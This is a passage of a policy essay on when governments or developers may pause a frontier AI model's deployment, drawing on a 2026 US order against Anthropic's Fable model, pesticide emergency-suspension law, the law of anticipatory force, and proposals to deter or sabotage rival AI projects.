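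Article 93 then lets the Commission ask the developer for safeguards if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate", which is a vaguer standard even though these measures are more drastic. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

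The Act protects developers better than Lutnick's letter did. The Commission must state its grounds and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then let the developer respond as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Commission could not have used these powers against Fable in June, because they took effect in August.

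California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. Either state might learn of a dangerous model quickly but have no power to act, and California's governor now wants to change that.

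An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary federal arrangement under which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Congress never made the arrangement compulsory, but the government is using the threat of export controls to enforce it. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

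### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Two days before the directive, Amodei had published an essay asking for a power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, modelled on aviation regulation. The June proposal limited this power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. It also called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026). Anthropic's objection to the Fable order was therefore consistent with what it had been asking for. OpenAI's proposal from the same period was weaker because its evaluator could not block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

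In his November essay, Amodei extended the power to training and internal use, subject to a defined administrative process. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. An agency, which he suggests could be CAISI, would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each one. It could hold back a model that passed a threshold without those safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent risk, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The agency would not have to prove that a particular model was dangerous, so the proposal is much closer to licensing than to an emergency power.

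Hot Air, which is hostile to the plan, argues that the rules would mostly benefit Anthropic because the outside evaluators come from a small circle that the company has funded or befriended. The article supports this largely with insinuation about people's private lives. Still, few people outside the companies can test these models well, and some of them know each other. A law that gives evaluators this much power would need rules on who pays them and where they have worked.

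Hot Air also reproduces a more specific criticism, that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress sets too low a threshold for frontier models. The draft reportedly sets it at 10^25 computing operations used in training, about 1% of what today's leading models use, while California and New York set it at 10^26. If the report is accurate, the draft could burden much smaller developers than Amodei says he intends, though Congress could fix this by raising the threshold.

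Another objection is that nobody checks the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei writes for pages about making AI behave but says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. The Fable case supports this worry, since the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Pentagon blacklisting when it issued the order. But the case also shows that officials can shut down a model without any new law. If Amodei's proposal were rejected, they would keep the power they used in June, without the limits he wants to place on it.

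Critics also point out that an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Hot Air cites Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in November that came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Like the argument against pausing alone, this objection applies mainly to misuse. A sensible statute would address it by requiring the agency to consider what attackers can already get elsewhere.

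Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A permanent ban would need a different justification from a temporary stop, because the decision-maker could not defend it as a way to allow time for a test.

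### Imminent hazard in pesticide law

For decades, American pesticide law has let regulators halt sales of a product in an emergency, and the courts have worked out when they may do so. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can take a pesticide off the market by canceling its registration, but the proceedings are slow. If leaving the pesticide on sale during the proceedings would create an "imminent hazard", the agency can suspend the registration until they finish.

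Under the statute, an imminent hazard exists when continued use during the time those proceedings require would be likely to cause unreasonable harm. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1972), a case about the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin, the federal appeals court in Washington warned against limiting the term to crises. The court said it was enough that serious harm was substantially likely during the year or two the process would realistically take.

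For AI, it is useful to define harm as imminent if it could occur before officials finish checking for the suspected capability. This definition also gives officials a reason to work fast, because a shorter check leaves less time for harm and so weakens the case for a suspension.

A manufacturer can normally demand a quick hearing before a suspension takes effect, but the EPA can issue an emergency order first if there is no time for one. In *Dow Chemical v. Blum* (1979), a federal court in Michigan considered an emergency order against the weedkiller 2,4,5-T. The EPA had issued the order just before the spring spraying season because of a study of miscarriages in Oregon. The court applied the 1972 test to a shorter period, the three or four months an ordinary suspension hearing would take. It considered how serious, immediate and probable the harm was, what the public would lose during the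 suspension, and what information the agency had when it acted. These nearly match the considerations in the threshold formula. The judge upheld the order, though he wrote that he would not have issued it on that evidence himself.

A pause of Fable would have met the test only if serious harm was substantially likely during the days or weeks needed to examine Amazon's report. It was not, based on what is public. A literal reading might be too strict for AI, because a 5% chance of a vast loss can justify a short pause even though it is not "substantially likely" in ordinary English. The *Dow* factors are more flexible, since a court can accept a lower probability when the harm is more serious.

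Governments can also wait too long to use emergency powers. In August 2024 the EPA issued its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years, against DCPA, a weedkiller that could harm unborn babies. The agency had first demanded safety data from the manufacturer in 2013 but did not receive a crucial thyroid study until 2022.

A pesticide maker needs EPA approval before it can sell a product, so the agency already has safety studies on file when a concern arises. AI developers usually need no such approval, so a government considering an emergency order against a model may have very little evidence of its own. That makes the procedure after the order more important.

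### What a fair order needs

The order should give written reasons. Officials and press reports gave at least three for the Fable order: the jailbreak, Chinese access to Mythos, and the risk of military intelligence use. Each calls for a different remedy. A developer can patch a jailbreak, cut off a suspicious customer or screen its users, but it can't tell which to do if the order doesn't name the problem. The reasons should also say why this model is more dangerous than others on the market. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's model and whether he had tested competitors' models in the same way (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). If any of the evidence is classified, the government can show it to a few of the developer's cleared employees.

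The developer also needs the evidence itself within a day or so, including the exact steps and the version of the model tested. The developer is usually the party best able to reproduce the problem and the only one that can fix it. Officials can leave out the name of whoever reported the jailbreak, and they should withhold a few test cases to check the repair.

An emergency order should expire unless the government renews it. Under pesticide law, an emergency suspension lapses after 90 days if the EPA has not begun proceedings to cancel the product or restrict its use. An AI order can be much shorter because the first tests are quick. Three days would be enough to reproduce most jailbreaks and try them on weaker models. If the result held up, the government could renew the order for two weeks, stating what it had found and what would end the restriction. Each renewal should require new evidence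 so that renewing the order doesn't become a formality.

Finally, someone other than the issuing official should review the order. Kessler attributed the assessment to CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the Fable order, so Lutnick was in charge of both the evidence and the decision. A court should have access to classified material and be able to hear the case within days, as it can for an emergency pesticide suspension. But judges tend to defer to agencies on technical questions, as the judge in *Dow* did, so a technical panel from outside the department should also check whether the tests support the order.

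With all of this in place, the government could still have restricted Fable on the evening of 12 June and supplied its reasons and evidence the next day. By 15 June, it would have had to either show that the bypass gave attackers something they could not get from a cheaper model or let the order lapse.

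## How the criteria differ from those for anticipatory force between states

States have argued for almost two centuries about when one may attack another to stop an attack that has not happened yet. Lawyers call this anticipatory force, which is pre-emptive if the attack is imminent and preventive if it is more distant. The decision resembles the decision to pause an AI deployment, since a government has to act on a suspected danger and may not have time to check it. But under the law on force, a suspected capability is almost never enough by itself to justify an attack. Whether a pause should meet the same standard depends on why the law is so strict.

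### The Caroline test

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada held an island in the Niagara River, and an American steamer, the *Caroline*, supplied them. On the night of 29 December, a British force crossed to the New York side, set the ship on fire and sent it drifting towards the falls. At least one American died. Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod* recounts that in January the US secretary of state demanded an explanation of the "outrage". The British minister in Washington replied that the ship was piratical and that destroying it was self-defence.

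The dispute resumed when New York arrested a Canadian, Alexander McLeod, over the killing. In April 1841 Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its men had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. In 1842 the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted this standard and maintained that the raid had met it. He regretted that Britain had not apologised at the time, and Webster did not pursue the matter further.

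Webster's standard is now the usual starting point for the law on anticipatory force, although the Caroline case, from which it comes, is a poor example of such force. The rebels were already fighting, so the British were interrupting an attack more than forestalling one. Webster's requirement that the threat leave "no moment for deliberation" is also too strict to take literally, because a state that has time to plan a raid has time to deliberate. Lawyers have kept the two underlying requirements that force be necessary and that it be proportionate to the danger.

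### What the UN Charter allows

In 1837 a state could lawfully go to war for almost any reason. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids the threat or use of force against another state's territory or independence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. States must immediately report any measures they take in self-defence.

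Lawyers disagree about whether Article 51 of the UN Charter allows force before an attack. Some read "if an armed attack occurs" literally, to mean that the attack must have begun. Others argue that by calling self-defence an "inherent" right, the Charter preserved the right states already had to act against an imminent attack. The International Court of Justice left the question open in its 1986 judgment on US support for rebels in Nicaragua.

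Both readings exclude force against a danger that may be years away, so this dispute matters less for suspected capabilities than it might seem. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) says that the United States and other countries accept force against an imminent attack, but that the US government has never adopted a right of preventive self-defence. The second claim is true only if the security strategy the government published in 2002 counts as policy and not as a legal claim.

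### Wider readings of "imminent"

The 2002 US National Security Strategy argued that the concept of an imminent threat had to change because terrorists and hostile states could use weapons of mass destruction without any visible mobilisation. It held that a greater threat strengthened the case for acting early, even when nobody knew the time or place of the attack. Similarly, in the threshold formula for a pause, a larger possible loss lowers the probability needed to act.

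Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more detailed test in 2012 for attacks by armed groups such as terrorists. He listed five factors for deciding whether an attack is imminent:

- how immediate the threat is, and what kind of threat it is;
- how probable the attack is;
- whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of attacks;
- how much harm it would probably do;
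- whether the defender will have another chance to stop it with less harm to others.

Under Bethlehem's principles, a state need not know where an attack will happen or its exact form, provided it has a reasonable and objective basis for thinking one is imminent. Critics objected that he had treated the legal opinions of a few powerful states as the practice of all. His factors also have no weights, so two governments can apply them honestly and disagree. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, used similar considerations to defend Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025, partly on the grounds that Israel would have had no later chance to remove the threat with less damage.

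The "last window of opportunity" test is more demanding. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, sets it out in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). The adversary must be capable of attacking and irrevocably committed to doing so, and the defender must be about to lose its last chance of an effective defence. If a hostile state has decided to attack in a year and will move its missiles into impregnable bunkers next month, Schmitt's test would allow the defender to strike this month, while Webster's would require it to wait. Schmitt's test relaxes the timing but still requires proof that the attack is almost certain.

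A UN panel appointed by Secretary-General Kofi Annan took a restrictive view of anticipatory force in 2004. It accepted force when an attack is truly imminent, and wanted the Security Council to act earlier on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, according to UN News' *High-level panel named by Annan proposes far-reaching changes to bolster UN* (2004). The panel said a state with good evidence of a more distant danger should take that evidence to the Council, which can authorise force even when no attack is imminent. If the Council refuses, the panel wrote, there will by definition be time for persuasion, negotiation and other strategies. The panel rejected unilateral preventive force because allowing one state to use it would mean allowing every state to.

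### Walzer, Luban and Doyle

Philosophers have mostly allowed force somewhat earlier than Webster did. Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state may strike first when another state has shown a clear intent to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and when waiting would greatly increase the risk. His example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and its leaders were talking of destroying Israel. Walzer considers the attack justified even though he thinks Egypt's president might have been happy to win without a war. He requires evidence of a present threat, so a neighbour's growing strength is not enough.

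David Luban's *Preventive War* (2004) examines what would happen if every state followed a rule allowing preventive war. Two rivals that are both arming could each claim the right to attack, and each would know that the other could too, which is a further reason to strike first. The rule would cause wars that neither side wanted. Luban makes an exception for threats from what he calls rogue states, which combine militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of violence and a growing ability to do harm, but he would allow only the likely victims to act.

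In *Striking First* (2008), Michael Doyle considers the law too narrow and the 2002 strategy too loose. He would judge a proposed strike by how many people the threat could kill, how likely the threat is, whether the response is necessary and proportionate, and how lawful each side's conduct has been. A state should go to the Security Council first and consider acting alone only if the Council fails. His approach most resembles a decision about a pause, because he weighs severity against probability. But he relies on states to estimate probabilities honestly, which they have not always done.

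### Osirak and Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel said that Iraq intended to make nuclear weapons and that the reactor would soon start up, after which bombing it could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. This was an early version of the last-window argument. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The United States, which voted for the condemnation, told the Council that a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another was not a sufficient basis for defensive force, according to Just Security.

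Later research weakened the case for the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had no real nuclear weapons programme before the attack and began a secret one because of it. The attack did force Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. But ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon, and the programme ended only after a war over Kuwait and years of inspections.

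The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was a much larger mistake. The United States and Britain said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Their legal case rested mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions, but their political case was the preventive one from the 2002 strategy. UN inspectors had been back in the country since November, and their head, Hans Blix, told the Council on 7 March that the remaining disarmament work would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

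The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein hoped to restart some of the work once sanctions ended, and left his enemies unsure about his weapons partly to deter Iran. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, whom American analysts could not question properly. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed.

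The governments did not wait for the inspectors to finish the check that mattered. The only apparent losses from waiting a few more months would have been reduced troop readiness and worse weather for an invasion.

### The strikes on Iran since 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and scientists. The United States joined on 21 June by bombing the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, according to the Lieber Institute's *Operation Rising Lion and the Self-Defense Condition of Immediacy* (2025). The day before Israel's attack, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations and said it could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. But nobody claimed that Iran already had a bomb, and the US director of national intelligence had said in March that Iran was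 not building one.

Schmitt thought lawyers could reasonably argue either side. Iran's leaders had repeatedly called for Israel's destruction, and Iran could have hidden a finished weapon underground, beyond the reach of an attack. He wrote that if it was unclear whether the leaders meant their threats, the side making them should bear the risk of a mistake. But American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again on 15 June, so Israel may have had alternatives left. He concluded that the attack did not meet the traditional standard of imminence.

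Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, called it almost certainly illegal. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025), agree with him that the law gives no right to preventive self-defence. But they defend the attack as an escalation of a war that Iran was already fighting against Israel through armed groups such as Hezbollah.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, with much less legal support than before. Shany and Cohen, in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), report a broad consensus among international lawyers that the attack exceeded self-defence. Even Schmitt had written beforehand that nothing like the June justification was available. The earlier strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme, which made the threat less imminent. *Three independent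 justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) is among the dissents, and an article in Just Security warns that some critics are more certain than the complicated facts allow.

In April the legal adviser to the US State Department gave the government's fullest defence in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). The memorandum states that the United States was not relying on imminence, because it and Israel had been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025. It argues that a state in an ongoing conflict need not keep reassessing whether force is necessary and proportionate. A footnote adds that the last effective chance to prevent a nuclear attack may come before a hostile state has obtained a nuclear weapon.

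The reply in Just Security is more persuasive. President Trump had himself declared the June war over, and the memorandum named no Iranian attack on either country since then. Omani mediators had said talks would continue the following week. The capture of a single soldier can be enough to create an armed conflict, and the memorandum also treats the rules on whether such a conflict exists as though they settled whether a state may start bombing.

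The dispute continues. In November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote in *Why US attacks on Iran violate international law?* that accepting possible future threats as grounds for force would make the prohibition on force meaningless. Many governments care less about the law than lawyers do. Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours, and Germany's chancellor said that classifying it under international law would have little effect. Still, the US government preferred to argue that a war was already under way rather than claim a right to strike a suspected capability, though its footnote comes close to claiming one.

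### Capability without hostile intent

A state considering an anticipatory strike has to find out what a particular government intends to do, because capability alone does not justify force. If it did, almost any state with a modern air force would be a lawful target for its neighbours, even though most will never attack.

A developer with a public model is in a different position. Suppose 10 million people use the model, and one in a million would carry out a serious attack if the model made it possible. With these invented figures, there would be ten attackers. Somebody will probably misuse the capability if it exists, so the main uncertainty is whether it does. A suspected capability can therefore be enough for a pause without evidence about any particular person's intentions.

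The argument is weaker for a model that only 50 vetted organisations can use. The developer then has to consider whether any of them is hostile, or careless enough to be hacked, and may find the risk low enough that a pause is unnecessary. If the worry is that the model will break into systems without being asked, the harm doesn't depend on any user's intent.

### Who pays for a mistake, and whether anyone can undo it

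A mistaken strike kills people who had no part in the decision, and retaliation can spread the harm much further. After the February 2026 attack on Iran, Iran mined the Strait of Hormuz and its drones hit countries that had not attacked it, striking energy sites in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, a Dubai hotel and targets in Kuwait (Opinio Juris, *The Best Available Self-Defense*, 2026).

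The threshold formula gives some idea of how much evidence of intent matters to the decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strike on a suspected weapons site would kill 500 people and has a 20% chance of starting a war that kills 50,000. Its expected death toll is 10,500. If the weapon exists, there is a 5% chance that its owner will use it and kill a million people, and the strike prevents half of those expected deaths, or 25,000. The strike then saves lives on average only if the weapon is at least 42% likely to exist. If the owner has only a 1% chance of using it, the strike prevents at most 5,000 expected deaths, so it is a mistake even if the weapon certainly exists.

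A mistaken pause mostly wastes money and time. It can do lasting harm to defenders, but the developer can at least switch the model back on, whereas a state cannot reverse a bombing.

A strike can also destroy the means of finding out whether it was justified. According to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), the IAEA has been unable since June 2025 to account for about 440.9 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, because attacks damaged the nuclear sites and ended inspectors' access. By the agency's yardstick, that is enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. A paused model, by contrast, stays on the developer's servers, and most of the reason to pause is that testers can still examine it as thoroughly as before.

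### Evidence, alternatives and review

An intelligence agency studies a weapons programme from outside, while the people running it try to hide it or, like Saddam Hussein, to seem stronger than they are. A developer owns the AI system it suspects and can start testing it the same day. The tests have limits, and a government may need the developer's help to run them, but either can usually learn much more about the system in two weeks than a state can learn about a hostile neighbour.

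Better access to evidence can support either a higher or a lower bar for pausing. If a reliable check takes six hours, a developer has less excuse for pausing without doing it. But the check also keeps a mistaken pause short. The bar for a brief initial pause can therefore be low, as long as the bar for extending it rises once testers have had time to work.

States are supposed to use force only after diplomacy, sanctions and inspections have failed or have no reasonable chance of working. Applied literally to AI pauses, this rule would be self-defeating, because the verification window would be over by the time a developer had tried everything else. A pause is more like an inspection than an attack, since it is one way to avoid needing more drastic measures.

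States also decide for themselves whether their use of force is justified. The Security Council can review a strike, but the United States can veto any resolution against itself or Israel, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Even a clear ruling could not restore what the strike destroyed, whereas a court can suspend a bad pause order while the model is still worth using. A developer that voluntarily pauses its own product needs hardly any review, although outsiders have good reason to want a review when it resumes deployment.

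Luban's worry about rivals is also much weaker here. If one developer pauses on thin evidence, its competitors have no reason to attack it first. They may have a reason to exaggerate reports about its models, since they would gain its customers during a pause. But a wave of needless pauses would be expensive and annoying, not catastrophic like a wave of preventive wars.

These differences justify a lower bar for a pause than for force, especially on intent and timing, but a pause still requires some evidence. The Caroline test is too strict for a two-day pause because it was designed for decisions to use lethal force. The 2002 strategy is also a poor justification for an indefinite pause, since its argument failed badly in Iraq.

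### Requirements that carry over

Necessity also applies to pausing a deployment, but less strictly. The decision-maker should choose the narrowest measure that would contain the danger while the suspected capability is checked, without having to exhaust every alternative first.

In the law of self-defence, proportionality limits force to what is needed to stop the attack. The force need not match the attack in kind, but it must not be used to punish. A pause should follow the same rule. If one of a developer's models has a flaw, a government should not take down three of them out of anger at the developer's past behaviour. Nor should a developer avoid a necessary pause because it has been cooperative.

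Necessity and proportionality should continue to apply after the decision to pause. Cohen and Shany say that most contemporary scholars want states to assess both throughout a conflict, which contradicts the State Department's view. Continued assessment matters even more for a pause, because the evidence can change every day.

The duty to report is the easiest requirement to copy. Article 51 requires states to report "immediately", but Israel sent its letter four days after its first strike in June 2025, and the United States took six days. In 2026 the American letter came ten days after the attack, according to McBrien's *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC* (2026). A developer or government can publish the reason for a pause much faster, since it has no military operations to protect, and can leave out details that would help attackers.

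Writing down the reason early also makes it harder to change later. During the first days of the 2026 war, Trump said that Iran had been about to attack first, his UN ambassador cited 47 years of hostility, and the secretary of state suggested that Iran would have retaliated against American forces for an Israeli attack. The secretary later retreated from that claim, and by April the government had stopped relying on imminence. Likewise, if a pause's official purpose moves from a jailbreak to a foreign customer to national security in general, nobody can tell what evidence would end it.

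Under the law of force, a strike is either lawful or unlawful. The legal scholar Julian Ku complains that this leaves little room to distinguish among very different uses of force. Criteria for pausing an AI deployment should not copy this feature, because whoever decides on a pause can choose a lesser measure when the evidence is weaker, such as vetted access or closer monitoring instead of full withdrawal.

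### When a pause stops being mild

The comparison so far has assumed a short, reversible pause. As a pause gets longer and broader, the standard of proof should move closer to the one for force, because the harm can become permanent. A model withdrawn for a year may never come back, because newer models will have replaced it, and a small developer may not survive the loss of its only product. A pause across a whole field could also delay a medical treatment, and people could die waiting for it. Those deaths count as much as deaths from a bomb, but they are easy to leave out of the calculation because the victims are much harder to identify.

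How a pause is imposed also matters. When the US government issued the Fable 5 order, it acted under its own law against a company on its own territory, which could lobby, sue and appeal to Congress. Foreign customers also lost access but had none of these options. If a state threatens to attack another state unless it stops an AI project, Article 2(4) applies even if the result is called a pause. It prohibits threats of force as well as force itself, unless the force threatened would be lawful.

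### Force against AI projects

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed something close to this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to fear that a rival could use a vastly superhuman AI to dominate them, or could lose control of it. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for such a system should therefore expect others to sabotage the project. The sabotage could escalate from spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War nuclear deterrence. The threat is meant to discourage such bids so that no state has to carry it out.

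Bombing a data centre for this reason would be very difficult to defend under the Charter, because training a model is not an armed attack. The case for striking would rest on what the system might be able to do and what its owner might then decide, which is the kind of reasoning the Security Council rejected over Osirak. A supporter could reply that the last chance to act comes before the system exists, as the State Department's footnote argues about nuclear weapons. But Schmitt's test would still require the rival to be irrevocably committed to attacking, and a company training a larger model is poor evidence of that. Lawyers disagree about whether a cyberattack that only corrupts a training run counts as force.

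The practical objections are also about evidence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot reliably tell how advanced a rival's project is. A state can use spies and satellites to count chips and buildings but may miss an improvement in the training method. It could therefore strike a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal also lacks clear red lines. Deterrence works badly if a government does not know which step will provoke an attack.

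Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information and that the alternatives are worse. They may be right that states will think this way whatever the law says. A threat could also persuade a government to accept inspections it would otherwise refuse. But Osirak is a discouraging precedent, because Iraq responded to the strike by hiding its work and trying harder. An AI project is easier to hide than a reactor once its developers have the chips, and they can keep copies of the weights in several places.

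Force could also back up an agreed pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that states should ban large training runs by treaty and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A treaty could give inspectors access and define a violation in advance, reducing the guesswork. It could not by itself authorise an attack on a country that had never signed it. The lawful route in that case is to take the evidence to the Security Council, as the UN panel recommended in 2004. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, can both veto Council action.
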